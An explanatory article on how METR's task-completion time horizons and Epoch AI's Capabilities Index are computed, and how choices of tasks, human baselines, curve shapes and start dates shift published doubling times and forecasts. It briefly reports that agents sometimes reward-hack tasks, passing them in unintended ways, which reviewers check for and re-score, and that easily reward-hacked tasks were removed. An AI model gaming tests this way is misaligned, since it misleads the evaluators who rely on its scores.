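# How Design Choices Affect Published Estimates of AI Progress

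## What the headline numbers are and how they are computed

Researchers usually measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. A benchmark can show which of two models is better at a given moment, but it is poorly suited to tracking progress over several years. Early models score near zero and later ones score near 100%, at which point the benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong models (this is called saturation). METR and Epoch AI publish measures that are meant to last longer. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can handle, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Public claims about the speed of AI progress often rely on either how long METR's time horizon takes to double or how many points the ECI gains in a year.

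METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models, sometimes before their release, largely to judge the risk that people lose control of them. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI and publishes trends. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI's method, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product. Many people rely on the two groups' results. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. The two groups also use each other's numbers. Epoch AI included METR's time horizons in its 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, and METR's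 November 2026 assessment of Anthropic tracked the company's progress on the ECI, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's procedure. It begins with a task suite, the fixed set of tasks on which METR tests the models. The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources:

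- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. METR wrote these to get a reading on models from before 2023.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours. One that takes just under an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.
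- RE-Bench supplied 7 hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours.

METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR calls these people baseliners and each timed attempt a human baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks because they had no baselines.

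The baseliners start each task without prior familiarity with the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it measures new models, compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

The models then attempt the same tasks. Because a model only produces text, METR puts it inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR calls the model and scaffold together an agent. Before the real runs, staff choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small, separate set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task; METR has since reduced this to six. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, converting graded scores with a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers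 also check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and re-score those runs where necessary.

What comes out is a success rate for each agent on each task, and the rates fall as tasks get longer. METR summarises the fall with a success curve, which it fits separately for each agent by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

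Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and $t$ is how long the task takes a human. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The regression estimates the slope $\beta$, which measures how steeply the agent's success rate drops as tasks lengthen, and the 50% time horizon $h$. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is 0.5.

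Kwa and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm. In a plain logistic regression, the base does not affect the horizon, because changing it multiplies $\beta$ by a constant and leaves the fitted curve unchanged. Base 2 is convenient because each unit then represents one doubling of task length.

Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6, which is roughly the slope implied by METR's finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The curve then gives the agent a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a one-hour task, 35% for two hours, 23% for four and 14% for eight. The agent therefore fails many tasks shorter than an hour and completes some that are much longer.

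The hours in the result measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate reflects the mix of tasks at least as much as the agent's reliability on any one of them. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 (which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time) succeeded on every run for around a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

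METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, to keep large groups of similar tasks from dominating the fit. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date. A frontier model is one that was the best, or among the best, on the metric when it came out. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

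$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

with $d$ the release date in days, $a$ the line's starting level and $b$ its slope. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential on an ordinary one. With base 2, $b$ is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is simply $1/b$. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The interval comes from 10,000 rounds of redrawing the task families, the tasks and the runs at random and repeating the calculation each time.

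The endpoints give a quick check on the regression. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times longer. That is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or about one every six months. This is close to the regression's estimate, which is somewhat slower because it also uses all the models in between.

METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic trend on the March 2025 data and found that the exponential fitted much better.

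### The published doubling times

METR's suite has gone through three versions, and a different headline figure came with each.

TH1, the 170-task suite, arrived in March 2025 with a doubling time of about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025.

TH1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, including 31 estimated to take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. With it, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. That estimate reflects both the revised suite and newer models.

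METR released TH2 in November 2026, after the older tasks had become too easy. Since May, METR had warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1. TH2 added tasks that are more open-ended and others that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Using TH2, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of any public model is 27 hours.

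These differences in doubling time compound. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, about 6.9 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues forecast when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours). Starting from 27 hours, that takes 2.6 doublings, or a bit over nine months at 3.6 months per doubling and a year and a half at seven months per doubling.

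The published doubling times have become shorter partly because they cover different periods. METR's 131 days is for models since 2023, and it did not replace the earlier seven months, which covers a longer period. In the same January announcement, METR gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, using the older estimates for the earliest models, and TH1 gave the same figure for that period. TH1 also gave 165 days for models since 2023, so most of the gap between seven months and 131 days comes from the choice of start date. The newest figure, roughly 110 days, looks like a further acceleration compared with 131 days, but a slight slowdown compared with the 89 days that METR's January data gave for models released since 2024. Journalists have also confused these figures. Newsroom America wrote that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to METR's later figure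 for models since 2023 and well short of the seven months METR published with the original.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI computes the ECI without timing people, using the scores of many models on many benchmarks (41 of them in mid-2026). Some scores come from its own test runs, and others come from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Because many of the models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, a statistical model can estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, much as an exam board can compare students who sat different papers. The output is one number per model, with an interval around it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* stresses that only differences between models carry information, since Epoch set the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has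 risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without that ability had been gaining about 6 points a year. The 14-point figure is the slope of a straight line through 13 reasoning models, each of which had the highest score when it came out, and the last of them dates from June 2026. Extending the line to November would put a new frontier model at about 168, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rate still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days.

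### Where someone had to choose

On the way to a doubling time, METR had to settle:

- which tasks go into the suite, and what kinds of work they stand for
- whom to time, how much those people know about the task beforehand, and what to do when nobody has finished it
- which scaffold each model gets, and what counts as a success
- the success rate at which to read off the horizon, and the shape of the fitted curve
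- which models belong on the trend line, on what date the line begins, and whether it is an exponential at all

Epoch AI did not time people, but it had to choose which benchmarks to use, how many scores a model needs to be placed on the scale, and when a new line starts (September 2024).

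## Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Some of these choices move METR's whole trend line up or down, and others tilt it. Written with the doubling time $D$, the line is

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{t}{D}$$

where $t$ is the time since some starting date and $a$ the line's level on that date. Suppose METR records every task at $c$ times its true length. Every horizon then comes out $c$ times too long:

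$$\log_2 (c\,h) = (a + \log_2 c) + \frac{t}{D}$$

The level is wrong, but $D$ is still right.

Now suppose the size of the error depends on the length of the task, so that recorded length goes as true length to the power $k$. If $k$ is above 1, METR overstates long tasks relative to short ones. The success curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so stretching that scale by $k$ stretches the logarithm of every horizon by $k$ too. (The curve slope $\beta$ shrinks by the same factor, and the predicted success rates stay as they were.) The trend becomes

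$$\log_2 h' = k\,a + \frac{k\,t}{D}$$

and the measured doubling time is $D/k$.

### What each error does to a forecast

An error in the level by a factor of $c$ shifts a forecast date by $D \log_2 c$, where $D$ is the doubling time. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by about 23 months if horizons double every 7 months, and by 12 months if they double every 3.6. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the group's summary of its first results, accordingly put the shift from a tenfold error at around two years. Smaller errors have little effect. METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated that using the arithmetic rather than the geometric mean of the baseliners' times would raise them by about 25%. If that increase were even across the suite, it would be a third of a doubling and would move the date by one to two months.

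The shift is also the same however far away the target is. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, gives a chance to check this. It compares two definitions of the 80% horizon, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and one for a task picked at random from all those of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these come out at 21.1 and 0.8 minutes, a gap of 4.7 doublings. At the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months, that should cost 20 months. Its exponential forecast for a one-month horizon does move by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, and so does its forecast for a 125-year horizon, from December 2032 to August 2034. (People who work on METR's statistics questioned the size of the gap, but the arithmetic is the same for a gap of any size.)

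An error in the slope matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's horizon were actually half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

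The published doubling times are far enough apart for this to matter. Here is what three years of growth does to an 8-hour horizon at each of METR's three headline figures (131 days is 4.3 months):

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Horizon after three years | In working months (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | about 280 hours | 1.7 |
| 4.3 months | 8.4 | about 2,650 hours | 16 |
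| 3.6 months | 10 | about 8,190 hours | 49 |

Shortening the doubling time by 16%, from 4.3 months to 3.6, triples the final horizon. Starting from 12 hours instead of 8 would raise the horizon in every row by half.

### Errors that grow with task length

A timing error can shift a doubling time by 16% even without being huge. Suppose METR records 8-hour tasks as taking 12 hours, gets the shortest tasks right, and overstates the ones in between by an amount that grows evenly with each doubling of length. The true range from 5 minutes to 8 hours covers 6.6 doublings, while the recorded range from 5 minutes to 12 hours covers 7.2, so $k$ is about 1.09 and the estimated doubling time is about 8% too short.

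If the short end is one hour instead of 5 minutes, three true doublings are recorded as 3.6. $k$ is then about 1.2, and the measured doubling time is about 16% too short, so a true 4.3 months becomes 3.6. The error at the long end is a bit over half a doubling in both cases, but it is a larger share of the progress in the shorter window. The same error therefore distorts trends fitted to a year or two of recent models more than trends fitted to the whole history.

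Kwa and colleagues encountered a much larger error of this type when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source software projects. Its task lengths are annotators' guesses at how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its own contractors, who did not know the code, try six of the tasks. On four tasks from the shortest category, which the researchers had set at 3.9 minutes, the contractors averaged 33 minutes. On two tasks set at 120 minutes, they averaged 132. METR explained that learning the code takes up much of the time on a short task but little of it on a long one.

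Taken literally, those few timings imply a $k$ of about 2.5. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, so the actual ratio was about 2. Six tasks are too few to estimate $k$ precisely, but an error in task lengths could plausibly account for the whole difference between the two doubling times.

For METR's own suite, even the direction of the error is unclear. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the times recorded for their long tasks were too short, because METR discards failed attempts and people fail long tasks more often. That would make $k$ less than 1 and real progress faster than reported. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alex Barry thought the times for most of the longest tasks were probably overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high.

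### Kwa's defence of the slope

In January 2026, Kwa responded to critics and over-enthusiastic readers in a note for METR. He conceded most of the uncertainty about levels, writing that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thought the most important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when it reaches one working month. He gave two reasons to trust the slope despite poor data on human times. First, adding random noise to the baselines had barely changed the results. Second, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grows with task length "wouldn't affect the doubling time much."

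The second argument holds for the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If 8-hour tasks are recorded as 12 hours and the error grows evenly over that range, the estimated doubling time is only about 4% too short.

But this protection depends on how wide a range of horizons the trend's own models cover. On TH1.1, the models since 2023 range from an early GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, according to METR. That is 6.5 doublings, so the same error would make the doubling time about 8% too short, and the correct figure would be about 143 days instead of the reported 131. The range from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, to Opus 4.5 is only 2.4 doublings, so the error would distort a trend fitted to those models more.

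In Kwa's note, his colleague Tom Cunningham cautions that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic mistake about their length could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths in TH1.1 are an expert's estimate rather than a measured time. Among tasks of eight hours or more, 26 out of 31 are estimates. These long tasks, whose lengths are the least certain, determine the newest models' horizons.

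The argument about random noise has also weakened as models have improved. Barry estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, and because it falls on the most recent models, it makes the trend less steep. When Kwa and colleagues ran their noise test, the best model had a horizon under two hours and was much further from the longest tasks in the suite than the best models are now.

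Kwa also wrote that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, at the early end of the line, has a horizon of 0.5 seconds or 3, since the slope is similar either way. Judging by the endpoints alone, this seems to understate the difference a little. A horizon of 0.5 seconds gives 13.7 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, or one every 5.4 months, while 3 seconds gives 11.1, or one every 6.7 months. The regression also uses the models in between, which reduces the difference.

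*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) provides the best outside support for Kwa. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about human times through to the horizons and the doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the levels were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Even if the oldest model’s horizon rose by 28% and the newest’s by 47%, the trend would gain only 0.2 doublings.

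METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR has not released the necessary data. If the harder tasks are mostly the longer ones, their recorded lengths would be shorter than the time a typical baseliner would need, so $k$ would be below 1 and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Sampling error, specification choice and a change in what is measured

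Doubts about a published doubling time come in three kinds. The first is sampling error, the difference that chance would make if METR drew another set of similar tasks. The second is specification choice, a decision about the data or the statistical model that reasonable analysts could make differently, such as the shape of the success curve. The third is a change in the quantity being measured, because a new task suite represents different work or someone redefines the horizon, in which case two different doubling times can both be correct.

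METR's confidence intervals cover sampling error. The redrawing behind them, called a hierarchical bootstrap, imitates drawing a new suite:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as before. Some families now appear twice or more, and others are missing.
2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of these tasks, draw from the agent's runs in the same way.
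4. Recompute the task weights, then fit the success curves and the trend line again.

The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times. The procedure starts with families because tasks in a family resemble each other. For example, one family consists of making crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can make one size can probably make another. Redrawing the tasks one by one would treat them as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

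The intervals are much wider for levels than for slopes. On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, while the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. Most of the sampling error therefore affects the level rather than the slope.

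The bootstrap does not vary the recorded task lengths or the form of the success curve. In a note for METR, Barry found that the draw of tasks often makes individual horizons uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, whereas other reasonable success curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. He was somewhat reassured that most alternatives stay inside the published intervals. But most of them also lower recent horizons, and redrawing the tasks does not average that out. In March 2025, METR was fairly confident of between one and four doublings a year, a wider range than the 1.5 to 2.2 implied by its doubling-time interval of 166 to 240 days.

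When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR pointed out, that interval describes how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. In TH1.1, 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some in revised form, so chance should move the estimate less than the interval allows. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different underlying trend.

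Redefining the time horizon can change the estimated doubling time far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which it is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners, based on METR's data on their attempts. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. METR's confidence intervals can't be used to judge that gap, because the two figures measure different things.

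## Which tasks are in the suite

A suite is a sample from the much larger set of software tasks METR could have used, and METR has changed its sample twice. The first change, from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, is the best evidence on how much the sample matters, because METR ran the new suite on 14 models it had already measured with the old one.

### The January 2026 revision

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. All the added tasks came from HCAST, and METR had left them out of the original paper but they had since passed its quality checks. The removals and changes mostly dealt with faults, such as confusing instructions, scoring errors, and tasks that a model could easily reward-hack. METR also revised the human time for 26 of the changed tasks.

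The revision cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR described the drop since 2023 as progress being 20% more rapid, which slightly understates it. The doubling time fell by 21%, but the growth rate, measured in doublings per year, rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times and got only shifts less than half as large.

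METR's horizons for individual models show where the change came from:

| Model | Released | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
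| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' horizons are lower on TH1.1 than on TH1 and recent models' are higher, so the trend line is steeper. For example, the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart. On TH1, Opus 4.5's horizon is 54 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On TH1.1, it is 91 times as long, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. About 0.6 of the extra 0.8 doublings come from GPT-4's lower horizon and 0.15 from Opus 4.5's higher one.

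Two points are not many, and METR's own trend lines have a different problem, which is that the TH1 and TH1.1 lines don't use quite the same models. Leaving out Claude Opus 4, which was behind o3 when it came out, the table has six models that each held the record at release. A straight-line fit to those six gives a doubling time of 172 days with their TH1 horizons and 137 with their TH1.1 horizons, so the change is about as large when the models stay the same. If only the two GPT-4 versions get their new horizons and the other four keep the old ones, the fit gives 145 days. That accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase in the growth rate. (METR switched to different testing software at the same time, but attributes relatively little of the change to that.)

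So most of the apparent speed-up came from a lower estimate of where AI stood in 2023. Some readers took the speed-up as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the update, called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant part of the release for people who follow AI and put current growth at about 10x a year.

The statistical reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian suggests a partial explanation for the large drop in GPT-4's horizon. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. A model's success rate therefore falls slowly across that range, so a small change in the success rate causes a large change in the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons near the bottom of that range, so a few more failures on the new or corrected tasks could have shortened their horizons a lot.

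Both suites give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but this does not show that changing the tasks had little effect. The two trend lines share their earliest points, because METR reused the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 rather than make the significant scaffold changes needed to rerun them. The revised suite also gives GPT-4 a lower horizon, which makes growth look slower before it and faster after it. Going by the endpoints, the doubling time between GPT-2 and the first GPT-4 lengthens from about 203 days to 222, while the one between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 shortens from 172 to 151. Growth after GPT-4's release in 2023 was therefore 18% faster than before it on TH1, and 47% faster on the revised suite.

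METR explained that it had updated its pool of tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria." It considered TH1.1 enough of an improvement to justify slightly changing the quantity being measured. That is easy to accept for the repairs, since we learn little about any model from a task with a broken scoring function. The 73 additions are harder to judge. METR added them because they were ready and had passed its checks, and there is no particular reason to expect tasks that are ready one year to be as hard for their length as those that were ready the year before. In its announcement, METR reported only the combined effect of the repairs and additions, though it did say that the process highlighted the importance of defining which distribution of tasks the suite is meant to represent.

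In his note for METR, Barry ranked the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in the results, ahead of all the choices in the statistical analysis.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

During 2025, the best models' horizons went from about one hour to nearly five, so most of the year's measured progress took place between one and four hours. TH1 had 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, made this its main objection and argued that nobody should base investment decisions or research priorities on so few tasks. (TH1 also had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but those are different ones.)

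A METR employee explained in the comments that the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that models' overall scores on it have risen roughly linearly over time. Another commenter pointed out that with perfectly even spacing, one could estimate a model's horizon almost entirely from the share of tasks it solves. TH1 had about seven tasks per doubling of task length between one and four hours. On this simplified picture, each extra task a model solves in that range lengthens its horizon by about 10%. If horizons double every seven months, that is about a month of progress.

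The post's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes when METR first published the chart. The model failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours, give or take 15 points, which would otherwise suggest a horizon somewhat above an hour. Most of the six failed tasks came from cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models for hacking. If so, the horizon partly reflected Anthropic's policy on hacking.

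One reply in the comments was that METR fits its curve to tasks of every length, so the estimate for a model with a horizon near two hours also depends on its performance on 20-minute and eight-hour tasks. This only helps if the assumed shape of the curve is about right, but one commenter had checked by estimating each horizon only from tasks of similar length, and found wider confidence intervals and a similar overall trend. Another commenter argued that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of models and similar trends in other datasets, rather than on a handful of tasks. One of the original paper's authors disputed some of the post's claims but listed the limited number and distribution of tasks among the main reasons people overrate the metric.

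These replies are convincing about the long-run exponential, but much less so about the trend over the most recent year or two. As a further commenter objected, the recent models' horizons all depend on the same thinly covered range. The revision a month later gave this objection some support, raising GPT-5's horizon from a little over two hours on TH1 to more than three and a half hours on TH1.1.

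### The shortest tasks

The estimates for the earliest models depend on the SWAA tasks, which are the shortest in the suite. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds, and HCAST has no tasks shorter than a minute. Without the tasks that Kwa and colleagues wrote for SWAA, METR could hardly have placed the earliest models on the chart, and the trend would have to start around GPT-4. METR would then have no basis for the seven-month doubling time, only the shorter doubling times for recent models. TH1.1 still has 66 SWAA tasks, along with 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench, so even a new measurement of GPT-2 might not have changed its horizon much.

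*How to game the METR plot* also questioned whether SWAA makes the link between task length and difficulty look stronger than it is. Kwa and colleagues had plotted models' average success rate on each task against the task's length, and length explained 83% of the variation (an $R^2$ of 0.83). The post claimed that a straight line fit well only for the SWAA tasks. A commenter reran the analysis without those tasks and found that the average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of length, compared with 7.2 in the original, but $R^2$ dropped to 0.51.

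METR's side replied that $R^2$ always falls when the range of lengths narrows. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the differences in difficulty for models, and $R^2$ would be zero. METR had built SWAA partly to widen the range, so that a real relationship would show up clearly. The statistical point is correct, and the unchanged slope supports METR. But the 0.83 describes how well length predicts difficulty between one second and many hours. Today's models differ mainly on tasks of several hours, and the 0.51 is probably a better guide there. Length leaves about half the variation unexplained, so it matters a good deal which tasks of a given length METR includes.

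### Public and private tasks

*How to game the METR plot* takes its title from a second worry. The paper that introduced HCAST describes each task and sorts them by length, so a developer could look up which tasks lie just beyond its model's horizon and buy training data for that kind of work. In the range that mattered in 2025, these tasks were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. The post argued that companies have commercial reasons to train on these skills anyway, and that the trend is therefore unlikely to carry over to other work. It did not accuse any company of buying such data to improve its position on the chart.

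Barry tested a narrower version of the worry, that models have seen the tasks themselves. About 15% of TH1.1 is public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. The public versions come with a request not to train on them. When Barry left the public tasks out, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

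Barry traced nearly all of this to RE-Bench. The table compares how often Opus 4.6 and its predecessor succeeded on the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving coding-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting results from a small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
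| Repairing a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thought the scores were legitimate. RE-Bench tasks require the model to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation tasks. He suspected that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's result.

The few RE-Bench tasks can have this much influence because they are eight hours long, which is close to the new model's horizon, and the suite has few other tasks near that length. They also seem to belong to separate families, in which case METR's weighting does not reduce their influence.

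Removing the public tasks changes the apparent speed of progress even more than it changes Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. A rise from five hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling every two months. Without the public tasks, the rise is only to 7 hours 11 minutes, which implies a doubling every five months, assuming that Opus 4.5, like most models, scores about the same without them. Two models are too few to fit a trend, but people react to each new point on the chart as it comes out, and here their reaction would depend on a handful of tasks.

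Barry's comparison cannot settle the broader worry in *How to game the METR plot*. If companies train heavily on cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering, their models will also improve on METR's private tasks, which cover the same fields. Keeping tasks secret protects against memorised answers, but scores can still rise because the suite covers what developers are already working on.

### Running out of long tasks

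By early 2026, the bigger problem was that the best models were solving most of the suite. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to find it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. TH1.1 added longer tasks, but none takes over 30 hours.

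With a curve slope $\beta$ of 0.6 again, the curve predicts that a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 31% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. On a task of about 15 hours, near the middle of the 8-to-30-hour range, it should succeed 45% of the time, and a model with a 24-hour horizon should succeed about 60% of the time. Across the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the difference between the two models comes to roughly five tasks. METR has to detect a doubling of the horizon from those five tasks and from smaller differences on shorter ones. That is a small margin, since four RE-Bench tasks were enough to move the estimate for Opus 4.6 by several hours.

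The confidence intervals reflect the problem. On TH1, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. With 31 long tasks in TH1.1 instead of 14, the ratio fell to 2.3. Opus 4.6 came out soon after, and Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimate of 12 hours for it, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had on TH1, before METR added 17 long tasks. It is also more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so METR has no data there and can only extrapolate from the fitted curve.

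In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The suite could show that the model was a good deal better than she had expected by then, but not how much better.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The 30-hour maximum is less than twice that length, so the suite has very few tasks that a model with a horizon above 16 hours is likely to fail.

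Long tasks are also hard to make. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that can't simply be split up, so it counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem. Someone has to design such a task, make sure it can be solved, and write a scoring function that accepts every good solution.

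### The November 2026 suite

METR responded to saturation with TH2, a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. Most of its human times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The suite also comes with a few tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse. The figures of 3.6 months and 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues published are for tasks with checkable answers. Faisal's title overstates the second figure, since 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days.

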